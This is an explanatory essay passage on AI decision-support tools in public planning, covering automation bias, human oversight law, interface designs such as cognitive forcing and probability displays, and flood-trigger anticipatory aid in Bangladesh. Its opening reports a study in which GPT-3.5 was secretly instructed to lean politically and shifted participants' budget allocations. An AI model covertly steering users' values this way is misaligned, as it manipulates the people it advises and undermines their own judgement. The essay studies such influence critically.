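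Dividing a city budget is closer to planners' work. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to act as a mayor and divide money between public safety, education, veterans and welfare. Each person proposed a split, discussed it with a language model, and then submitted a final version. The model was GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI system, which the researchers had secretly instructed to lean liberal, conservative or neither way.

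Democrats who talked to the conservative version of the model took 5.7 percentage points of the budget away from education and gave veterans 5.5 more. Republicans who talked to the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and gave education 5.0 more. Recognising the bias did not reduce its effect, though people who reported knowing more about AI changed their allocations slightly less. All participants had recorded their own allocation beforehand, so answering first protects people only partly at best. Nearly half asked the model for its opinion, and a busy official might well do the same.

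### Whether the choice was the person's own

Measuring accuracy requires correct answers, and nobody has a correct answer for how much a hectare of wetland is worth. So when an official switches from plan P to plan Q after seeing a recommendation, the switch can't be scored as a gain or loss in accuracy. The official may have noticed for the first time that Q halves the expected deaths, or may have just deferred to the tool. A high accuracy score for the tool's flood forecasts doesn't show which happened.

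Experimenters can get better evidence by showing two similar groups of officials the same results, recommending P to one group and Q to the other, and comparing what each group approves. Since both groups would have the same facts, a large difference in approvals would have to come from the recommendation. The trolley and budget experiments used roughly this method, but their participants were members of the public who would not be affected by the result.

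*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) examined how an AI advisor's recommendations and reasons affect whether people choose it. The study measured the values of 121 people, then showed them three AI advisors' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. One advisor recommended the option that fit the person's values but justified it with a competing value. Another used the person's own values to argue for the opposite option, and a third matched both the decision and the reasons. When people chose which advisor to ask, they most often picked the one that shared only their reasons, in 40 per cent of cases. For new tasks, their preference shifted toward the advisor that matched both. People chose no advisor in 12 per cent of cases when the AI would only be consulted, and in 38 per cent when it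 would act for them.

These were hypothetical choices about private life, but the same distinction applies to public plans. This winter, the dam's manager might keep the reservoir half full to protect the town, while the software recommends the same level because it brings in the most hydropower income. If electricity prices change, the software will recommend a different level, and a manager who has grown used to agreeing with it may not notice that its recommendations were never based on the town's safety.

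### One minute to decide

Military planners have begun to test software that proposes courses of action. *COA-GPT* (2024), by researchers at the US Army's laboratory, describes a language model that drafts several plans within seconds for a commander to revise. Faster drafting may increase the pressure to approve plans quickly.

In *Algorithms of War* (2023), Ruben Stewart and Georgia Hinds, advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross, discuss such decision-support tools and illustrate automation bias with Patriot, an American air-defence system that fired on friendly aircraft in 2003. In one case, the software classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and the crew shot it down, killing both airmen. The British board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they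 had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

The Patriot crew had formal authority to hold fire but very little means of using it. An official who receives a 300-page flood analysis on the morning of the vote is in a similar position. Unlike a campaign planning tool, though, Patriot controls a weapon, and staff who review a campaign plan normally have much longer than a minute.

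### Oversight that protects the tool

Ben Green makes a broader case against relying on such reviewers in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argues that people mostly can't catch an algorithm's mistakes, which the policies rely on them to do. He says the requirement then makes matters worse, because an agency can cite the human reviewer to justify adopting a tool it could not otherwise defend.

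Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even if that person had little control. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. At the dam, the official who signed for the high reservoir would take the blame, rather than the analysts who left out the very wet winter.

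Defenders of oversight can reply to Green that people do improve on a machine when they have knowledge it lacks, as the bird experiment suggests. Local officials often know things a planning model leaves out. A flood plan may also go through months of hearings, whereas much of the research on oversight concerns people judging one case after another. These are good reasons to keep human review, but not to assume that it works. Before an agency adopts a tool, Green would require it to publish evidence that the tool is suitable and that the proposed oversight is effective. An agency could do this and still leave the final choice to people.

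Elish's argument also needs a limit. Blame should fall on whoever had control, so officials with real power to refuse a plan shouldn't be able to blame the software. The Tornado inquiry followed this principle fairly well by listing the missile classification rules, the training and a probable fault in the jet's identification equipment among the causes. Planning agencies could do the same if their records named who chose the weights and the ranking rule, as Luo and colleagues want for a simulation's scenarios.

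### What the law counts as a human decision

The best-known test is in Article 22 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions, all with safeguards, for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. An organisation might try to avoid the rule by having an employee sign off each result.

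In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder for a scoring company to avoid the rules on automated decisions by saying that its clients decide. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked how SCHUFA weighted her data, it cited trade secrecy and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The CJEU ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was poor. The CJEU also noted that under a narrower reading, the agency would not have to give the woman an explanation, and the lender generally couldn't give one.

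This test measures what people do with a score, regardless of who has formal authority. An agency could apply it to a planning tool by counting how often its officials have rejected the top-ranked plan. A count of zero would be a good reason to check whether officials are deferring to the tool, though it would not prove that they are, since they might share the values behind the ranking.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), legislators have delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and until 2 August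 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market before the relevant date generally falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, distinguishes this involvement from human intervention, a review that someone can request after an automated decision. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* explains that the reviewer must be able to change the result. In practice the distinction is unclear, and the ICO's *ADM impact assessment*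 (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

Most of these rules would probably not apply to a flood or climate plan. The British provisions cover only systems that make decisions "about a person", according to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, and Article 22 has the same focus. A resident may have a right to human review when software decides which households get flood compensation, but probably not when it uses rainfall and river levels to rank plans for a whole valley, even though those plans determine whose street floods. The AI Act's entry for critical infrastructure covers safety components in services such as water supply, so it might apply to AI that controls a dam's gates but not to the study used to set the rule for releasing water. An ordinary simulation model may not meet the Act's definition of AI at all. Residents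 would then have to rely on planning law, public consultation and the courts' general power to review official decisions, none of which was designed with ranking formulas in mind.

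## Interface designs meant to keep the choice with people

An agency can try to keep its officials from routinely approving a tool's recommendations by changing what they see and when. Researchers have tried delaying the recommendation, replacing it with evidence or probabilities, and letting people change the settings or the simulation itself. Most of the experiments used tasks with a right answer, such as estimating house prices or solving word puzzles, so they measure mistakes better than they measure whether a value judgement was a person's own.

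### Asking before telling

In one design, an official ranks the plans before seeing which one the tool recommends. Psychologists call this kind of step "cognitive forcing", and it is meant to stop people from accepting wrong advice by reflex. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, may have to rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs in a study of 199 people. Participants saw a photograph of a meal, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and replaced it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times out of four. The forcing designs made people answer before seeing the AI's advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to see it. Other participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. The table gives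 the results for choosing which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, though people without any AI did far better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy by about five percentage points when the advice was right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that forcing reduces reliance on correct advice.

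The three forcing versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to think that committing to an answer works better than a short wait. People rated the forcing versions as more complex. People who enjoy demanding thought gained more from them. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised this group's share of fully correct swaps from 2 to 11 per cent, while the change among other participants was small enough to be chance. On a planning committee, the design might therefore give more influence to members who already like reading technical reports.

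Later tests have had mixed results. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review an AI's plan and draft for several writing tasks, some with planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed drafts less often than those who answered what-if questions, but not significantly less often than those who did neither. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, looking for assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback than doing neither. Participants considered the what-if questions more helpful.

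*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations in judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. By contrast, *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy in predicting diabetes.

Some researchers have tried showing only part of an explanation, so that people must work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two such studies, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected short texts. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. Anyone can check a proposed path by adding up its steps, so making people reconstruct it may have given them more work without leading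 them to check it much more carefully.

A planning agency could ask officials to commit to values as well as plans, for example by writing down the largest flood loss they would accept for the town. Officials could still be influenced, as the city-budget experiment showed, but their first answer would at least let them see how much their views had changed and ask themselves why.

### Evidence without a recommendation

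In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI" as an alternative to tools that give advice, even delayed advice. The person picks an option to examine, and the tool provides evidence for and against it. The tool may filter out unlikely options but need not recommend one. Miller wants people to rely on the evidence and to control which options they explore. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024), for example, presents a demonstration tool for skin cancer images that lets users see the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis.

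Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that measures each piece of evidence by

weight of evidence = log [P(x | h) ÷ P(x | not h)]

Here h is a possible answer and x is something the user can observe. If a central location is four times as common among expensive houses as among others, it counts in favour of a high price. If it is equally common in both groups, its weight is zero. People can also give a feature less importance than the model does. For example, a doctor might ignore dense hair in a skin image even if the model strongly associates it with a diagnosis.

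In the main experiment, 302 people judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them. One group saw the model's answer and the evidence for it, another saw that evidence without the answer, and a third saw the evidence for each of the three price levels.

| | Answer and evidence | Evidence for the hidden answer | Evidence for all three prices |
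|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Average time in minutes | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Showing people evidence for every price greatly reduced their agreement with the model's wrong answers and took no more time. But it also led them to reject some correct answers. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate model, these mistakes would outnumber the ones the design prevented unless the model was wrong more than about 24 per cent of the time. People can also rely too much on the evidence. For one expensive house, the evidence pointed strongly to a medium price, and everyone who saw it chose medium.

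Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no gain in accuracy from giving people evidence on request instead of a recommendation. In his experiment, 375 people estimated the probability that each of four Germans earned more than the median income. He scored the estimates by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. The average score was 0.200 without AI, 0.173 with a bare recommendation, and 0.230 with evidence on request, but differences of this size could be due to chance. Participants took about 52 seconds per person judged with evidence on request and 41 with the bare recommendation. In explaining their reasoning, participants with either kind of AI help mentioned fewer of the person's characteristics than those without it, so withholding the recommendation did not make people examine the case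 as closely as they did on their own.

The two tasks differed in several ways. Kornowicz's model was only slightly better than unaided people, so using it well could not have helped much, and users had to click to see the evidence.

Accuracy can also hide a change in how people decide. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. They measured how much evidence people required before saying yes:

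c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

A higher c means that a person demands more evidence before accepting a theme. It is calculated from the shares of real and false themes the person accepts, each converted into a position on a normal curve. Compared with no AI, a bare recommendation lowered c by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Evidence without a recommendation did not significantly change c. Accuracy was about the same in every group, but the evidence-only group took 48.5 seconds per decision, against 28.9 for those who saw a bare recommendation.

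Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias". It wasn't necessarily harmful, because participants without AI were very cautious. Whether people should demand less evidence depends on which mistake is worse, as it did when the dam's analysts had to decide whether to include a very wet winter. If a recommendation makes officials more willing to accept that a plan is safe, it shifts risk onto the town, even if the number of mistakes stays the same.

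In flood planning, the tool could list the futures in which each plan does well or badly and who gains or loses in each. Labelling anything as evidence "for" a plan would still require a value judgement. A higher lake helps the farms but endangers the town, so the list should name the people affected and let the reader decide whether that counts for or against the plan.

### Likelihoods instead of instructions

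A forecaster can tell a road manager to salt the roads tonight, or report the chance of ice and leave the decision to the manager. If salting costs C and an icy, unsalted road costs L, salting pays on average when

chance of ice > C ÷ L

If salting the roads costs $1,000 and ice on unsalted roads would cause a loss of $6,000, salting is worthwhile when the chance of ice is above about 17 per cent. An instruction to salt has a threshold like this built in. A town with a hospital on a steep hill might want a lower threshold, but its manager can't apply one without knowing the chance of ice.

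The psychologists Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc compared giving people probabilities with giving them advice in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012). In three experiments, people played the manager of a road maintenance company, who could pay for salt or risk a larger penalty if the roads froze. They saw forecasts of the overnight low temperature, in some cases with a probability and in others with advice on whether to salt. Probabilities improved decisions overall and increased trust in the forecast. People who saw them took worthwhile precautions and avoided unnecessary ones more often than people who saw only a temperature. They were also less put off when the forecasts became less accurate.

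LeClerc and Joslyn found in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015) that frequent false alarms made people less willing to follow advice, and that adding a probability improved both their willingness to follow it and the quality of their decisions. A dam operator who is told to release water for three storms that never arrive may think the tool is broken. If the tool had also given each storm a 30 per cent chance, the operator could see that three misses in a row are unremarkable.

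An AI's confidence in its own answer is different from the probability of an event. A road manager can compare the chance of ice with the cost of salt, but if an AI is 70 per cent confident in the advice "salt", the manager can't tell how likely ice must be before the AI recommends salting. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference when they showed one group the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure. *First Impressions*, however, cites a study of house prices in which confidence scores helped people judge when to trust a model.

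At the dam, if the chance of a dry winter is 20 per cent, the half-full plan has a lower average loss than the high reservoir once the chance of a very wet winter passes about 9 per cent. If each dollar of flood loss counts twice as much as a dollar of lost crops, the threshold falls to about 5 per cent. A tool that reports the probability lets managers apply either threshold. But managers need a probability they accept, which may exist for the next few days and probably doesn't for the 2050s. Reporting the share of simulated futures that contain a flood instead would bring back the problem of people reading an ensemble as a forecast.

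### Controls for weights and goals

When people disagree about values, the tool can let them change the settings and show which changes alter the preferred plan. This is meant to expose unnoticed defaults, such as a formula that treats flood losses and crop losses as equal because nobody entered another number.

Suppose the dam's managers have a slider for how many dollars of crop loss are as bad as one dollar of flood loss. They choose the plan with the lowest average loss, and the chance of a dry winter is again 20 per cent. The screen could show this:

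| Chance of a very wet winter | Keep it high | Keep it half full | Keep it low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Below 1.9 | 1.9 to 7.8 | Above 7.8 |
| 15% | Below 0.6 | 0.6 to 2.4 | Above 2.4 |

Someone who sets the slider at 2 prefers the half-full plan at either probability, so they don't need to settle the hydrologists' disagreement, but someone who sets it at 1 does. Displaying switching points can therefore show people which disagreements matter to their choice, and they don't need to give an exact weight if they know which range it falls in.

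A control that lets users change the goal works similarly. The four water plans were ranked earlier by the share of futures in which they meet a goal, set as a percentage of the region's needs. Plan B alone ranks first when the goal is above 20 and up to 35 per cent, plan D when it is above 45 and up to 55 per cent, and plan A when it is above 70 per cent. At other levels, there is a tie for first. An official who moved the goal from 50 to 60 per cent would see plan D lose its lead, which matters if nobody can explain why the goal was set at 50.

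The number of controls grows quickly with the number of objectives and futures. Shavazipour and Stewart illustrate their planning method with an investment problem that has two objectives and nine possible sequences of economic conditions. The decision maker has to set a goal for each objective in each sequence, 18 in all, and the formula also contains 18 weights. Few officials would set 36 numbers thoughtfully. An analyst could set most of them and leave two or three to the official, but choosing which ones to leave is another form of agenda control.

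*Visible Reasoning* (2026) describes a related control for AI advisers on careers, investments and travel. The screen ranks the sources that influenced a recommendation, and users can remove one and run the system again to see whether the advice changes. Twenty-five software and AI professionals and 25 students tried it. The researchers asked for a thumbs up or down on whether the ranking helped people understand and trust the recommendation. The ratings don't show whether anyone chose differently, and greater trust counts as a success even if the advice was bad.

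Sliders also make it easy to start with a favourite plan and search for weights that justify it. This is hard to prevent, but it does less harm if the final weights are public and others can move the sliders back.

### Comparing many plans on one screen

Analysts who don't want to combine objectives can show the whole set of plans. Osika and colleagues describe the common displays. In a parallel coordinates plot, each objective has its own vertical axis and each plan is a line that crosses every axis. A scatter plot compares plans on two objectives at a time. A heat map uses colour for the scores, so a planner could give each plan a row and each future a column, and look for rows with few dark cells. In linked plots, selecting a plan in one display highlights it in the others.

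These displays are meant to prevent a single score from hiding a trade-off. A heat map of the four water plans would show that A does very well in two futures and nearly fails in the driest, while B is mediocre in all of them. But the designer still has to choose the colours. If every cell below 50 is red and every other cell is green, the map simply applies the satisficing rule, and a reader can't tell a score of 49 from a 5.

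Charts become harder to read as the number of objectives grows. Osika and colleagues' parallel coordinates plot for a simplified Nile problem is already cluttered with only four objectives. Showing every pair of objectives in its own scatter plot takes six plots for four objectives and 45 for ten. Osika and colleagues also cite a finding by Dy and colleagues that people can consider only a limited number of dimensions at once. Software can compress many objectives into a two- or three-dimensional picture, but this distorts the distances between plans, so two plans that look alike may differ on something a resident cares about.

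Another approach is to find patterns in the set of plans and show people those instead. A program can group similar plans, or derive simple rules that separate the plans people like from the ones they don't. A committee might then compare five groups before looking inside one. This reduces the reading, but someone has to decide what counts as similar, as with choosing the most "different" energy plans.

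### Exploring a simulation together

The designs so far present results after the simulation has finished. In *WhatIf*, Li, Shirado and colleagues (2026) let people intervene while the simulation runs. They built their system to plan the evacuation of an outdoor graduation ceremony, working with emergency planners at a medium-sized American university over 16 months and six rounds of design. It simulates 12,278 people. A language model decides where each simulated person wants to go and gives a reason, while conventional software handles movement, crowding and hazards. To keep the simulation fast, the language model makes a new decision only when a simulated person's circumstances change.

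Users can move police officers, close exits, rewrite announcements or add a fire, and see the crowd respond within seconds. They can question a simulated person about a decision, rewind the simulation, and branch off to try something else. Discussion exercises can't show how thousands of people might react, and most simulations can't be changed while they run. The system is meant to address both weaknesses.

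Five planners from the university tested the tool. Each spent 30 minutes on a guided tornado exercise and 45 minutes planning alone for an armed attacker, and three of them then worked together for 40 minutes. The most useful discovery was that people who couldn't use stairs had only one accessible exit, and in some simulated evacuations they had to cross the whole stadium to reach it with an attacker present. The team had not raised this in earlier discussion exercises. They could have found the same problem by carefully studying a map of the ramps, but apparently nobody had done so with an attacker in mind.

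Surprises also made the planners examine their own assumptions. One planner was frustrated when simulated people ignored his announcement and kept heading for an exit near a fire, then realised he had assumed everyone would obey. In the group session, one person operated the software while the others pointed, questioned and argued. The group reached one of the best simulated outcomes, with the fewest deaths, but all three had already practised on the same problem alone.

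The planners also found serious faults. Simulated people facing an attacker gathered in orderly groups instead of scattering, and one planner traced this to a rule that made them seek agreement with their companions before moving. Another noticed that the simulated people gave overly similar answers in interviews. Experts could catch these errors because they knew how crowds behave, but a village council might miss them.

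The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the value of the system from that of spending two hours thinking about evacuations with colleagues. All five participants came from one team, and three had taken part in the design interviews. Li and colleagues say that the system is for exploring and criticising scenarios, and that its results should not be treated as forecasts or final recommendations. Within those limits, the system kept the choice with people better than most designs because it did not select a plan for them to approve.

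### A record of the choice

A tool can also log the value judgements behind a decision, with the name of whoever made each one and a note of which settings nobody changed. A record for the imaginary dam, where the managers kept the reservoir high, might include these entries:

| Judgement | Setting | Who set it | What would change the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a very wet winter | 5% | The hydrologist | A chance above about 9% |
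| Flood dollars against crop dollars | Equal | Nobody (default) | A flood weight above about 1.9 |
| Rule for combining winters | Lowest average loss | Nobody (default) | Choosing the smallest worst loss |

A resident who read this would know that two of the three judgements came with the software, and that a fairly modest change to either would have protected the town better. The same information would also help an inquiry blame the right people.

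Keeping this record should take little staff time, because software can do most of it automatically. The record is harder to interpret, because a flood weight left at 1 looks the same in the log whether an official thought carefully about it or never saw it. Asking for a written reason would separate the two cases, but only until officials start pasting in the same sentence every time. The record also covers only judgements that the software represents, so it would omit a wetland that nobody measured.

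### Which designs change decisions

| Design | Evidence that it changes decisions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Asking before telling | Controlled experiments, with mixed results | Effort, and less use of good advice |
| Evidence without a recommendation | Controlled experiments, with mixed results | Often slower |
| Likelihoods | Weather experiments found better decisions | Needs credible probabilities |
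| Controls for weights and goals | Proposed; *Visible Reasoning* measured opinions only | Many settings |
| Linked plots and heat maps | In use, but their effect on choices is unclear | Clutter |
| Shared simulation | Five users, no comparison group | Long development |
| Decision record | Proposed | Some staff time |

The likelihood experiments come closest to what planners need, because they let people weigh the cost of a precaution against the loss it might prevent. But the experimenters fixed the costs so they could score each decision as good or bad. An agency choosing an interface now has reasonable grounds to show probabilities for short-term operations. For long-term planning, it could show evidence on every plan without marking one as best, and accept that officials will sometimes ignore good analysis.

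People also leave many controls unused. When Kornowicz put the evidence behind two buttons, only 63 per cent of participants opened both sides in every round, although they could earn more by judging well. The planners who used WhatIf made 259 changes to the simulation in their individual sessions but inspected only 32 simulated people, and one said the system had so many features that she sometimes forgot she could inspect people. An official may likewise never move a slider for flood losses, and the agency could then claim that the official chose the weights when the programmer had set them.

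Requiring people to choose every setting by hand would probably produce careless answers. It might be better to require a decision only where a plausible change to a setting would change the plan. At the dam, with a 5 per cent chance of a very wet winter, the software could hide its recommendation until the managers had said whether a dollar of flood damage matters more or less than 1.9 dollars of lost crops.

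## Acting on thresholds agreed in advance

Questions, sliders and lists of evidence only help officials who have time to use them. A flood forecast may give five days' notice. An official who has to find money, compare plans and consult colleagues in that time will probably approve whatever the software recommends, or act too late. The alternative is for people to debate the plan months earlier and agree in public on a trigger, such as a forecast river level, and on what to do when the forecast crosses it. Software or a duty officer then takes that action.

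Acting on thresholds agreed in advance is decision automation, but people have already made the value judgement. They made it before they knew which villages the next storm would hit, so they had less reason to favour their own. Nobody then has to argue for spending the money while the water rises. *The Price of Preparedness* (Labeille and Kirby, 2026) uses Somalia as an example of what can happen without such an agreement. Forecasters gave increasingly dire warnings for 11 months before the United Nations declared a famine there in July 2011. Most of the international response came after the declaration, and nearly 260,000 people died.

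### The cost-loss rule

The road manager's rule for salting also works for flood relief. An agency should act when the chance of a flood is above C ÷ L, where C is now the cost of early relief and L is the loss that relief prevents if the flood comes. If the chance is p, acting gains p × L − C on average, which is positive only when p is above C ÷ L.

If relief costs $1 million and would avoid $4 million of losses in a flood, it should go out when the chance of a flood is above 25 per cent. At 30 per cent, ten such payments would cost $10 million and avoid about $12 million of losses, even though about seven of the ten would be followed by no flood. The $4 million is L, which includes only the damage that early relief prevents and may be a small part of the flood's total damage.

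This version counts every dollar equally. If losses to the poorest count double, and all the avoided losses would have fallen on them, the benefit rises to $8 million and the threshold falls to 12.5 per cent. The trigger therefore depends on a welfare weight, even if nobody stated one, as well as on other assumptions.

| Assumption | Act above |
|---|---|
| Every dollar counts equally | 25% |
| Losses to the poorest count double, and all avoided losses are theirs | 12.5% |
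| Losses to the poorest count double, and half the avoided losses are theirs | 16.7% |
| Dollars count equally, but late relief avoids only $2 million | 50% |
| Dollars count equally, and the money is worth $600,000 to recipients even without a flood | 10% |

In the last row, a false alarm wastes only $400,000, and the $4 million is the money's benefit beyond its ordinary value.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out from an agency's threshold how much it implicitly values households' losses. An agency that faces the costs in the first row but waits until the chance of a flood reaches 50 per cent is acting as if each dollar those households lose were worth 50 cents. It may have a good reason, such as a fund that can pay only once a year and should be saved for a worse flood, but it should be able to explain that reason.

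There is little evidence on real costs. *The Economics of Early Response and Resilience*, an older summary of country studies, found that one correct early response plus two to six early responses to crises that never came would cost as much as one late response. That corresponds to thresholds of about 33 to 14 per cent.

### A flood payment in Bangladesh

Aid agencies call this approach anticipatory action. They agree beforehand which forecast will trigger funding, where the money will come from, and who will do what with it. One of the best-documented cases is a UN pilot on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh in July 2020.

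The Bangladesh Red Crescent Society and the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre had already developed a trigger, which the UN adopted, according to Scott (2023), in *How Can Anticipatory Action Reach Scale and Sustainability*. It had two stages:

1. **Readiness:** a global model gives more than a 50 per cent chance that, ten days ahead, the river will carry over 100,000 cubic metres a second for three days. Agencies then check their lists and prepare.
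2. **Activation:** the national forecasting centre predicts, five days ahead, that the water at one gauge will rise more than 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. The cash then goes out.

*Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh* (Hassan, 2021) explains how the designers chose a threshold of 0.85 metres above the danger level. The one-in-ten-year flood, estimated from 55 years of records, is a metre above the danger level. A survey and consultations in one district found that, at roughly that height, water covers the floors of houses and people have to leave. The five-day forecast was typically wrong by 15 to 30 centimetres, so the designers lowered the threshold by 15. That forecast gives a single water level with no probability, so nobody could apply the cost-loss rule to it directly. Lowering the threshold partly serves the same purpose, because it reduces missed floods and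 increases false alarms.

Setting the trigger at the house floor was a value judgement. In the surveyed area, cowsheds flood every three to five years and wells every five to eight, and crops flood more often than either. Choosing the house floor meant treating those losses as part of ordinary life. That is defensible for a fund with limited money, but a family that lives off its cattle might have chosen a lower trigger.

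The readiness forecast for the river came on 4 July, within days of the agreement's approval, and within four hours the UN's emergency fund confirmed $5.2 million for the agencies. The activation forecast followed on 11 July. From 14 July the World Food Programme (WFP) sent 23,434 households 4,500 taka each by phone, enough for about two weeks of food. In the 2019 flood, cash from the same fund arrived 100 days after the peak.

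### What the early cash did

Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early*, surveyed 9,038 households by phone 10 to 12 weeks after the payments. The comparison group was households on the same lists that WFP could not pay because they lacked a working account with the only mobile-money company it used. These households were similar to the paid ones in most respects but had slightly less schooling, and other differences could remain because payment was not random.

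| | No payment | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Children ate three meals the day before | 80% | 84% |
| Took some action before the flood | 53% | 59% |
| Life satisfaction (0 to 10) | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| An adult went a whole day without food during the flood | 29% | 11% |

The last row comes from a smaller survey that relied on people's memories, conducted five months after the payments. By then the differences in children's meals and life satisfaction had disappeared, although adults in the paid households were eating better.

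These are useful gains from a payment that covers two weeks of food. Pople and colleagues could not compare early cash with the same cash delivered soon after the flood, so their study supports paying early over leaving people without help for months, but it does not establish that payment has to come before the flood. Among households paid on the first day, those with more time before the flood peaked locally did slightly better on two measures, but that could be due to chance. The evidence from Mongolia is stronger. Mercy Corps' *Anticipatory action synthesis of impact evidence* (2026) reports that outcomes there improved with each extra day that aid arrived before an extreme winter.

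The comparison group also shows the effect of a choice that the trigger did not cover. WFP used a single company for speed, and many poor families got nothing because they had the wrong phone account. WFP reached about 38,000 households by phone and paid 23,434.

### False alarms and missed floods

Hassan tested the two-stage trigger on records going back to 1987. The readiness stage would have fired five times, and the water passed the activation line after only two of those alerts. The water also passed that line three times with no readiness alert. The designers had allowed for such misses by letting the five-day forecast release money without an earlier alert. A false readiness alert wastes only the preparation, and if cash goes out and no flood follows, the money still reaches poor households.

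The river had already crossed the threshold once that summer, on 29 June. It stayed above it for 39 hours, but the rule required a forecast of 72, so nobody was paid.

Agencies had more difficulty in later seasons. In 2022 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization bought animal feed because it expected the activation stage to follow. The trigger never fired, the feed could not be kept for later because it spoils, and the fund did not reimburse the purchase. Preparation can be the main expense in other programmes too. In Turkana, Kenya, the International Rescue Committee registered 1,300 households and spent about $112,000, or roughly $86 per household, on a programme whose threshold was never met, so none of the households received cash.

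A serious flash flood also struck north-eastern Bangladesh in 2022. The agreed trigger covered only river floods in other districts, so the anticipatory money was not released, and better forecasts of the Jamuna would not have helped. The UN fund did send ordinary emergency aid.

In July 2024 two organisations on the Jamuna reached opposite results, so a family's chance of early help probably depended on which one covered its village. The UN framework released its money, and Financial Protection Forum's *Anticipatory Action in Bangladesh* (2025) reports that it reached 478,140 people. The Red Crescent's readiness stage was also triggered, and volunteers collected details from about 5,800 households. But on 14 July the forecast showed the water falling, so the 4,200 households due to receive cash got none, according to the *Early Action Protocol Activation Report* (2025) from the International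 Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC). In September the IFRC launched an appeal for 400,000 people affected by the monsoon floods.

Agencies have kept revising the rules. The *Anticipatory Action Framework* (2025) from OCHA, the UN humanitarian office, introduced better forecasting models and a new action plan for river floods in Bangladesh. For a flash-flood activation there in April 2026, WFP combined rainfall forecasts with river levels to reduce false alarms. Fiji's framework for 2025 to 2027 adds rainfall triggers to its wind triggers, according to FBC News' *Fiji receives disaster preparedness funding*. The rainfall triggers should catch slow, wet cyclones that a wind threshold would miss. In July 2026, South Sudan's authorities and aid agencies triggered the country's first drought plan, for nearly 66,000 people, according to allAfrica's *As a Mighty El Niño Deepens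 Global Hunger, Early Action Pays Off*.

### Maps of actions and switching points

Planners can also use thresholds in plans that last for decades. In 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel and two colleagues published a method called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Planners draw a map like a railway diagram, in which each line is a possible action. A line ends where the action stops meeting its goal, and stations mark the points where people can switch to another line. Planners also choose signposts, measurements that show when a switching point is near. In *Managing deep uncertainty*, Kwakkel describes the change as a move from planning in time to planning "conditional on observed developments".

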